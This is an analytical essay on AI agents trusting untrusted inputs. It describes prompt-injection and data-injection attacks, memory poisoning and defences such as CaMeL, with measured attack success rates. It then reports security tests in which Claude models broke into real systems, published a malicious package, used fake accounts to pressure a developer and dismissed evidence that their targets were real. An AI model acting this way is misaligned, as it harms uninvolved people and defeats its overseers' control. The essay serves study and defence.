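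Where documents are almost always right, a more elaborate method adds little. At π = 0.99, Pham and Tran's system beat the best existing method by only 1.5 points with Qwen, a gap that could be chance, and it took 5.2 seconds per question compared with 0.07 for the simple reader. A company that answers questions from its own well-maintained manuals can reasonably let the model follow them. On the open web, π is lower and varies with the question, and an average over many questions gives little protection when someone can plant a document to answer a particular one.

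## Hostile text in what an AI agent reads

A planted document can trigger actions as well as wrong answers, because many language models now act on what they read. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, for instance to read email, run code or make payments. If a user asks an agent to summarise new messages and one of them contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent may carry it out. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It is direct if the order comes from the person typing to the model, and indirect if it comes from something the agent reads.

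### Why orders and data mix

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one long sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. The model has learned in training that it should usually treat the parts differently, but nothing forces it to. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the vulnerability to prompt injection to this mixing. He writes that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while safely applying them to another.

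Hostile text can contain a hidden order, as in the example above. It can also make a false claim without ordering anything, such as that a supplier has changed its bank details. The agent then has to decide whether to believe the claim, as it would with an honest but mistaken document, except that here someone chose the error. Hostile text can also contain only true statements, selected to mislead.

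Selection is hard to detect because every statement would pass a fact-check. Suppose 80% of buyers review a product favourably if it is good, and 40% if it is poor. Five favourable reviews picked at random are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times as likely if the product is good, so an agent that started at even odds should now be 97% sure it is good. But a seller with a hundred reviews can find five favourable ones whether the product is good or poor. If the seller picked the reviews, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

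Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that reasoning about filtered evidence is very hard because the reader has to update on the fact that the source chose to report something, which requires a model of the source as well as of the world. The agent in the example could avoid the problem by picking the reviews itself. It could also ask for 60 favourable reviews out of the hundred, which a poor product would almost never have.

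### Training the model to rank its sources

Most work on hostile text has gone into defending against hidden orders. In 2024, OpenAI researchers began training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from tools ranks lowest. The model trains on conversations where these levels conflict and learns to follow the higher one. This defence depends on the model's judgement of where text came from and whether it is an order.

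Other defences use a second model to filter the text, or a check that the attacker doesn't know about. Many did well against fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's rules. After each failure, an automated search or a human attacker could revise the attack and try again. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had found success rates near zero. The table gives results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

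| Defence | What it relies on | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on earlier attacks | 96% |
| Model Armor | A filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A filter | 71% |
| MELON | A hidden second run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

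With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The prime-number test described at the start had the same weakness, since its error rate on random numbers did not apply to numbers chosen by an attacker. People also succeeded more often than automated search. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in an online contest together succeeded in all of them.

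These results don't rule out training as a defense. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, meaningful robustness came only from training against attacks that improve along with the model. Developers have since moved toward this kind of training.

### Measurements on current models

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's success rate in resisting indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of 18. It also reports a 99.99% success rate on tests of the instruction hierarchy. If injection attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 of them for an even chance of success, up from about 18. But the test attacks come from the same GPT-Red programme as the training, so an attacker who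 uses different methods may succeed more often.

Anthropic reports similar progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the true success rate were 2.3%, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

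Public contests provide a check from outside the laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people attempted 272,000 attacks on 13 models. About 3% of the attacks succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust. Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest because old attacks soon stop being informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

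The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel planning and office software, fixed hidden instructions succeeded against a GPT-5.2 agent 0.2% of the time. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against the same model and 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the most effective DTap attacks redirected a confidential email to the wrong recipient, so the agent still did roughly what the user asked. A model can also get a low rate without good judgement. One weaker model did better than GPT-5.2 partly because it overlooked the planted text.

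The number of attempts matters too. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Attacks must therefore fail nearly every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so the figure of 330 attempts for Astra is only a rough guide. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

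Added safeguards can help even if a determined attacker can eventually get past them. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the success rate of its own adaptive browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Both laboratories still depend on a model recognising hostile text, and a user with access to bank accounts may want a defence that works when the model misses it.

### Following one request through CaMeL

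Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, lets a model read untrusted text without letting that text determine the agent's actions. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the tools. Willison gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. Plan. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder to it.
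2. Fetch. The interpreter gets the email and labels it as coming from an untrusted source. The label also records who may read the data.
3. Extract. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
4. Track. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Check. Before sending, a rule in ordinary code examines the recipient and its label. The interpreter sends the reminder if the address is one the user already trusts, and otherwise asks the user or refuses.

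Suppose the email contains an order to forward the inbox. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it cannot forward anything, and the privileged model never sees the order. A cleverer attacker would make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. An earlier design by Willison, which had the two models but no labels, would have sent the reminder to that address. CaMeL catches the substitution at step 5 because its labels record where the address came from.

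CaMeL relies on the user's request, the labels and the rules, so it can be safe even when both models are easy to fool. But somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the interpreter prompts the user for approval too often, the user may start approving everything.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Other researchers have re-run CaMeL on versions of AgentDojo and found that it greatly reduces how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that a GPT-5.2 agent completed 86.5% of ordinary tasks without CaMeL and 36.5% with its strictest setting. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59.

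Some of CaMeL's security came from the agent doing very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacks that CaMeL had stopped without finishing the user's task. In 84% of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before ending with a message.

Not all of this loss is inherent in the design. The privileged model must write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and that the original CaMeL tests added it. If a re-run left it out, missing documentation explains part of the loss. *MetaPermit* also used a single model, MiniMax-M2.7, and describes its figures as out-of-the-box performance.

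Better documentation won't help with some tasks. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's note requests, the right plan depends on the note, which the privileged model never reads.

The labels can also miss the influence of untrusted text. Suppose the program marks an invoice as approved, then removes the mark if the quarantined model finds a problem. If hostile text causes the model to report no problem, the removal never runs, and the approval keeps its trusted label even though it depended on untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a leak of this kind and notes that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labels are complete.

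CaMeL checks one action at a time, so it may find a missing step late. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only at the disconnection step, after all the analysis. The paper's extension converts the program into a diagram of possible steps and checks every path before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and can repair the plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

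### False facts in trusted places

An agent can carry out exactly the task it was given and still do harm if an attacker has changed the facts it relies on. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. For example, an email's text comes from whoever wrote it, but the mail system supplies the sender field, so an agent reasonably gives that field more weight. A strict program keeps the two separate, but a language model infers the structure from how the text looks, so an attacker can write an email in which part of the body looks like a second email from somebody else.

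Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on commercial agents. A planted product review led a web agent that was trying to read more reviews to click a button that placed an order. A coding agent mistook a stranger's comment for one from the project's maintainer. In another case, because of a false record, the agent believed it had already inspected some code, so it moved to accept malicious code without looking at it.

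In tests of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without an agent's other defences, data injection succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on structured records, such as emails and calendar entries, and 33% to 100% of the time on web pages. GPT-5.2 agents with various defences then faced 108 data injection attacks and 935 ordinary hidden instructions. The hidden instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence, while data injection succeeded up to 50% of the time.

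The filter flagged 35% of the hidden orders but none of the false data, because the false data contained no order to detect. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request did little better, since the actions did match. The table shows the defences with the clearest trade-off.

| Defence | Data injection succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
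| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting each tool (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% |

The mail system's real sender field carries a random tag that the attacker can't guess, so a forged field lacks it. The tags don't help when the agent adds up a whole list, because a false entry can change the total without imitating any particular field.

CaMeL's normal setting let 23.1% of the attacks through. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a programming error that dropped the label when the quarantined model extracted a value. The strict setting, which also tracks indirect influences, stopped every attack.

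Whether the strict setting is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Suppose one task in a thousand meets such an attack. On these figures, Progent is worth adding if a successful attack does more than about 190 times as much harm as a completed task does good. Replacing Progent with strict CaMeL is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 2,000. The ratio could be higher than that for a bank transfer, but probably not for a summary of product reviews.

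Asking the user to approve each action protects users less than it might seem to. The Hacker News points out that the coding agents explain their reasoning before asking, but the explanation is based on the false facts and looks sensible. However, the attacker needs to know how the agent formats its data, and no one has publicly reported the attack being used outside research. Woohyuk Choi told the same outlet that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack works, but that his team had not heard of any fix.

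### False memories

Many agents keep notes between sessions, so a false fact can affect them for months. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes attackers who plant content in an agent's memory through a normal interaction. They don't need direct access to the memory, because the agent writes the entry and later retrieves it.

When an agent saves an observation to memory, it becomes part of the agent's prior. Suppose an agent reads on a web page that a supplier has changed its bank account, and saves the claim as a note. A month later, it finds the note among things the user told it, with no sign that the claim came from a web page. The agent may then mistake a genuine invoice with the old account number for a forgery.

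The remedy is to store each entry's provenance with it. *CaMeLoT* offers a suitable rule: every derived value gets the label of its least trusted source. But if the agent keeps summarising its notes, this rule soon labels almost everything as untrusted. If 5% of notes are untrusted and each summary draws on 20 of them, only 36% of the summaries are free of untrusted material. If the agent then combines those summaries 20 at a time, almost none of the results are free of it. A useful memory therefore has to keep the original entries and their labels, so that the agent can check the particular fact a payment depends on.

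In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan note that clearing a contaminated memory loses all the context, while summarizing the conversation can preserve the injection.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not treat them as orders. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives tool outputs, attachments and quoted text no authority by default, though a user can delegate authority to them, for instance by asking the model to follow the steps in a file.

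The two documents differ more on claims of authority. In the Model Spec, a message's authority depends mainly on its position in the conversation, so a user message that claims to come from the developer still has only a user's authority. The constitution relies more on judgement. It tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to examine requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

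That asymmetry matches the earlier calculation about shutdown orders, where a false order to stop did much less harm than a false order to proceed. It has the same weakness, because anyone who can forge a request for caution can make the agent less useful.

Under the constitution, Claude may also trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of a low-quality website. This is a sensible starting point, but rating whole tools is too coarse. In the coding attacks, the tool that fetched the comments worked correctly, but a stranger had written them. An agent needs to trust the author field supplied by the tool and doubt the comment next to it, so it has to be able to tell the two apart.

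### Whether anyone can check the grading

Software can record which tool returned a piece of text, and a digital signature can show who sent a message. With CaMeL, an engineer can read the rules and see which label blocked an action. When a model judges for itself how much to trust a source, it leaves no such record, so developers have to infer that judgement from its behaviour. They could give the model the same claim from different sources and measure how much its answer changes, as Du and colleagues did with different wordings. But an average over ordinary cases is a poor guide to the cases an attacker will look for.

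Schneier and Raghavan argue that the integrity of inputs is the central problem. An enemy could jam a fighter pilot's radar, but its returns still had to obey physics, while an attacker can write anything in text. They also doubt that today's language models can be fixed, because no mechanism marks which tokens have authority, and each proposed way to separate trusted text from untrusted text gives the attacker something new to imitate. They think an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

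The measurements from 2026 count against the strongest version of this view. Hidden instructions now succeed far less often in many tests, and the agents haven't become less capable. Random tags also cut data injection by about two fifths, while lowering the share of tasks completed by three percentage points. But the evidence on data injection supports the central claim, since the defence that stopped every attack did so by tracking where the data came from, though it had serious drawbacks.

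Even perfect records of where each text came from would solve only part of the problem. A signature on a bank's message proves that the bank sent it, but not that the bank is right. If a seller chooses which five product reviews to show, signatures proving that real buyers wrote them don't correct for that selection.

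## When a model explains away true evidence

Defences against hostile text make an agent doubt what it reads, but an agent can also do harm by dismissing true evidence. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. For most of that time, they described those systems as simulated or part of the exercise, despite many signs that they were not.

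### Trapped priors

A trapped prior is a belief so strong that its holder reads contrary evidence as support for it. For example, someone who is sure that dogs are dangerous sees one run up to be petted, mistakes it for an attack, and becomes more afraid.

Under Bayes' rule, a strong prior makes a belief slow to change, but the direction of the change depends only on the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone has judged 99 of the last 100 dogs to be dangerous, and a wagging tail is five times as likely from a safe dog as from a dangerous one. Seeing the tail wag should lower the probability of danger from 99% to about 95%, and meeting enough friendly dogs would end the fear.

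The person must therefore be misinterpreting or misrecording the evidence. They may be counting their own prior as a new observation by rounding 95% up to "dangerous" and adding this dog to the tally, which now stands at 100 out of 101.

A model can also explain away true evidence by stretching its favoured explanation until it predicts everything. Suppose an agent in a test finds what looks like the internet, and considers a simulated internet ten times as likely as the real one. If a simulation would reproduce each realistic detail only half the time, independently, ten such details raise the probability that the internet is real from 9% to 99%. If the agent instead assumes that the simulation is perfect, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 9% whatever it finds. But a perfect copy of the internet is much harder to build than a crude one, so an agent that assumes a perfect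 simulation should also give that explanation a much lower prior.

A diverging Kalman filter behaves similarly when its gate discards the readings that could correct it. Unlike the filter, a language model can write a plausible reason for each rejection.

### What happened in the tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth case, which it had found in August among transcripts that its first search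 had missed.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. The model reached the internet after about 30 actions. It then published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, to get its fictional target to install it. This took more than a thousand actions, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

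Early in the run, the model noted that the registry "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing there would be a real attack. One action later, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic reports that its main reasons were that it didn't recognise the authorities vouching for the websites' identity, although they were genuine, and that the computers' clocks showed 2026. When outside scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

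The model could recognise the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified the output as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it didn't address whether the output was real.

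Researchers then replayed the run from chosen points after editing what the model had just read. The table shows how Mythos 5 responded.

| What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the systems were real, just before it committed to the package | Admitted that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went outside the exercise about as often as before (45%) |
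| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish |
| A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, as the last thing it read | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| No reminder | Never stopped |

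### Prompt, evidence or task

One explanation is that the model trusted a false prompt too much. A model should usually give its developer's statements more weight than text from a tool, and here the developer was wrong. Anyone told that an exercise is simulated would reasonably discount a single realistic output. The gap between 79% and 1% doesn't rule out this explanation, because the separate copies lacked both the prompt and the run's history.

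Anthropic had claimed that the environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Within 30 actions, the model had found something that looked very much like the internet. A source that appears to be wrong on one point deserves less trust on others, but the model still treated the simulation claim as nearly certain.

The model may have given too little weight to its tool results. That would explain why it dismissed some outputs, but stronger evidence should then have changed its actions as well as its words. Further signs of reality made the model 77 percentage points more likely to admit that the target might be real, yet barely changed its actions. Its estimate of that possibility could have risen only from 1% to 20%, but a 20% chance of attacking an outsider is still reason enough to stop.

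The remaining explanation is that the pull of the task bent the model's reasoning. Several of Anthropic's results support this:

- Researchers paused the run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting this peaked at about 88% just after the model chose its plan, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when it published the package.
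- The model admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read.
- When it had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

A separate incident in late July supports the same conclusion. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted harmful code and created false accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so this error did not require a misconfigured connection.

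Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports on Anthropic's replays of that run. The model began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. This kind of information was therefore far more effective before the attack began than afterwards.

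Anthropic calls this effect momentum. A language model tends to continue a text in the way it began, so a long record of attacking can make further attacks likely even without a deliberate excuse or a drive to finish. The reminder's effect might also fade because of distance alone, since models often give recent text more weight. Researchers could test this by placing three neutral turns between the reminder and the decision. If the reminder then worked as well as when it came last, the fading would be due to the model's own activity.

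Another test gives better evidence that the task itself mattered. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its practice target when the target shut down partway through the exercise. The model searched for the target on the internet and broke into an unrelated company's system. Anthropic then replayed the run with an approved command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. A model that was only continuing its own pattern would have had less reason to give up so quickly.

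Mythos 5 probably got its initial belief from the false prompt, then kept it because it was committed to the task. "Trapped prior" describes what the model wrote well, but only partly explains what it did. If the belief alone had driven the attack, weakening that belief should have had more effect.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a test). Its main evidence was the models' chain of thought, the text they write while working out what to do. Anthropic concluded that the models believed the internet was a simulation because they kept calling it one.

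By September, Anthropic regarded this as a mistake. It wrote that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. The replays and the separate copies gave it evidence independent of the model's explanation. It now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had also written to Congress to blame the misconfiguration, and later walked that back.

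The July account had also presented the internal research model's behaviour as somewhat reassuring, because the model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack unprompted. In replays from that point, the model stopped attacking within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, half the runs would still be going after about 120 actions. The chances may not be independent, in which case some runs might never stop.

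The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem mainly to the supply chain for evaluations, because the same partner built all four exercises. Anthropic agrees that properly isolated machines would have prevented the incidents. But the lack of isolation doesn't excuse the models' behaviour, since a model will eventually be given false information about its surroundings and should still act safely when that happens.

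### A model that knew its target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in an exercise about a fictional company. After failing to find the flag there, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name, and in four runs it attacked the real one. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

When Anthropic asked this model during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. But it also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system, apparently because it could reach the site from the exercise and the names matched. When researchers asked who had granted that authorisation, it answered every time that nobody had.

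More evidence that the site was real did not correct this error. In replays, the model engaged with the real site 69% of the time, and 67% of the time after researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

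Opus 4.7 had also put an average probability of 25% on the company being unconnected to the exercise. That was enough doubt to stop and ask, but in its reasoning during replays of key moments, it questioned ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

Models other than Claude make this error too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into a real website in another Irregular test because the site had the same name as the fictional company.

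### How far to trust the findings

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which investigated its own models and used other Claude models to grade many of the results. Anthropic considers comparisons between conditions more reliable than single percentages, because a badly calibrated grader would affect both sides of a comparison. The wording of a question also changed the models' answers. A replay starts partway through an attack, so the model may continue misconduct it would not have begun.

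The evidence from inside the model is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that turns a network's internal activity into a written description. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, 44 had descriptions containing signs that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can contain false details, and Anthropic calls these results inconclusive, so they don't establish that the model knew the environment was real and hid it.

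AISI provides an outside check, although the incident was its own. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the GitHub test. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack 0% to 13% of the time in Anthropic's replays of the same incident.

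Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI's researchers told the model plainly that its target was a real person outside the test. In Anthropic's replay, by contrast, an outright statement stopped the original plan completely. That statement came immediately before the decision and described a particular computer, so such statements may work only when they are recent and specific.

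Another weakness of simulated copies is that a model is right to call them simulated. In Anthropic's own version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was fake, so their runs can't show whether they would also have dismissed real evidence on the real internet.

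METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. It had apparently not published its findings by early November 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's August report. METR's 5 November report on AI research at Anthropic is also separate from the investigation, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

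### Dates and other milder cases

Mythos 5 treated the correct year as proof that its surroundings were staged. In one of Anthropic's later stress tests, a model argued that certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025, so the 2026 dates it saw had to be fake. The internal research model considered a similar idea, that it was in a sealed replica of the internet set in the future.

A model can make this error because the latest events in its training data look like the present. But developers release a model months after its training data end, and people then use it for months or years. The model should therefore expect the date to be later than anything in that data, and a clock that shows a later year is ordinary evidence that the clock works.

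In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a harmless case in which Google's Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of faking the articles he showed it. It accepted the date after he turned on its search tool, which let it look for evidence he had not chosen.

A model may behave the same way even after it corrects its belief about the date. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning from the AISI incident in which the model accepted that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real", then decided that the developers were part of the test. It replaced one failed justification with another, which again suggests that it was choosing reasons to fit its conclusion.

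Training may also have given the models a prior in favour of simulation. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or application was simulated. In one episode, it used a colleague's payment card to buy a ticket on the grounds that it was in a sandbox, which was true. Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulated, a model may assume it is in a simulation whenever it is uncertain. Such a prior would be badly wrong in deployment, even though it was accurate in training.

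### Testing the doubt

An agent that suspects it is in a simulation can test the idea. The internal research model wrote about 50,000 tokens while running such tests and still concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Separate copies judged that 66% of its test results pointed to the real internet, but the model had read only 31% of them that way.

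The model had applied different standards to evidence that the system was real and evidence that it was simulated. When a certificate exactly matched the genuine, publicly known one, the model did not treat the question as settled. But it counted a reply that came back in 0.155 seconds as a sign of simulation because the reply seemed too fast. The model could have reduced this bias by writing down, before each test, what result it expected from a real system and what result it expected from a simulated one. A result it expected equally from both could then not count as evidence for either.

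Even a well-run test may not end the danger. When researchers gave this model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, in every replay it left those targets alone but then began searching for others that might be simulated. Testing whether a system is real would not have helped Opus 4.7, which needed to find out whether it had permission.

### Judging evidence outside its context

Developers could also have a fresh copy of the model examine tool outputs as they arrive, without seeing the first copy's plans and conclusions, so that it has no commitment to protect. In both cases that Anthropic measured, separate copies recognised much more of the evidence that the situation was real than the model in the run did.

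The value of such a check depends on how often separate copies call a *simulated* output real, a figure Anthropic does not give. If they do so 20% of the time, a verdict of "real" has a likelihood ratio of 79/20, or about 4, and several independent verdicts would be strong evidence. If they call a good simulation real 70% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.1. The right test would mix outputs from real and simulated systems and count both kinds of error.

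A fresh copy may also lack facts it needs, such as a genuine agreement with a system's owner. It is better suited to raising an alarm than to making the final decision, and the alarm should pause the run until a person has looked at it. If the alarm only adds a warning to the conversation, its effect may fade within three turns.

### Acting as if the consequences may be real

The model can follow a safer rule without settling whether it is in a test. Suppose that completing an exercise is worth one unit and attacking a real outsider does 1,000 units of harm. Under the threshold from the braking example, the model should stop if the chance that its target is real exceeds about 0.1%.

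Researchers asked Mythos 5 for this probability while it was trying to register an account. It answered 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less when they asked why it was continuing. At 1%, attacking has an expected value of about −9 units, so by its own estimate the model should have stopped. It replied that registering an account was harmless in itself. That was true, but registering was one step in a plan to publish a harmful package, and the rule has to apply to the whole plan.

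The rule makes testing harder, because developers cannot measure a model's abilities if it treats every practice target as possibly real and refuses to attack it. Listing the systems that belong to the exercise would avoid most of this problem, because the model could attack those and leave everything else alone. None of the four prompts contained such a list. Developers would still have to isolate the machines, in case somebody put a wrong address on the list.

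The model also needs a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine.

Training can make a model more likely to stop when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic has exercises in which such an obstacle makes the task impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting this. It left early versions of these exercises out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the final model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained from the same midpoint with a wider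 set of these exercises averaged about 2.8. The improvement is clear, but the tests were simulated and some severe cases remained.

Evaluators can apply the same rule to what they observe. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If evaluators excused every such case, a model that always described its situation as a simulation would never fail a test.

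As with orders to stop and to proceed, how much evidence a model needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Mistaking a practice target for a real one usually just leaves an exercise unfinished, while mistaking a real target for practice harms someone who never agreed to take part. A model should therefore need much more than a sentence in a prompt before it treats a target as practice.

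## Accidents in aircraft and cars, and what to do when inputs cannot be trusted

Accident investigators can often reconstruct, second by second, what each sensor reported and what the software did with it, so they can ask whether weighting the same inputs differently would have prevented deaths.

### Too much trust in one sensor

On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. A wing at too steep an angle stalls and loses lift. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing designed MCAS to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

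On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used the reading without checking it and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 the following March, the reading jumped to about 75 degrees in less than a second, and 157 people died.

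A check that rejected impossible jumps could have caught the Ethiopian fault, but probably not the Lion Air one, because a steady offset produces no jump. Comparing each aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors would have caught both faults, but MCAS used only one sensor. Two sensors can't show which of them is wrong, but the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the software could stay off whenever they disagreed. Boeing's revised version does this.

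### A track lost at every new label

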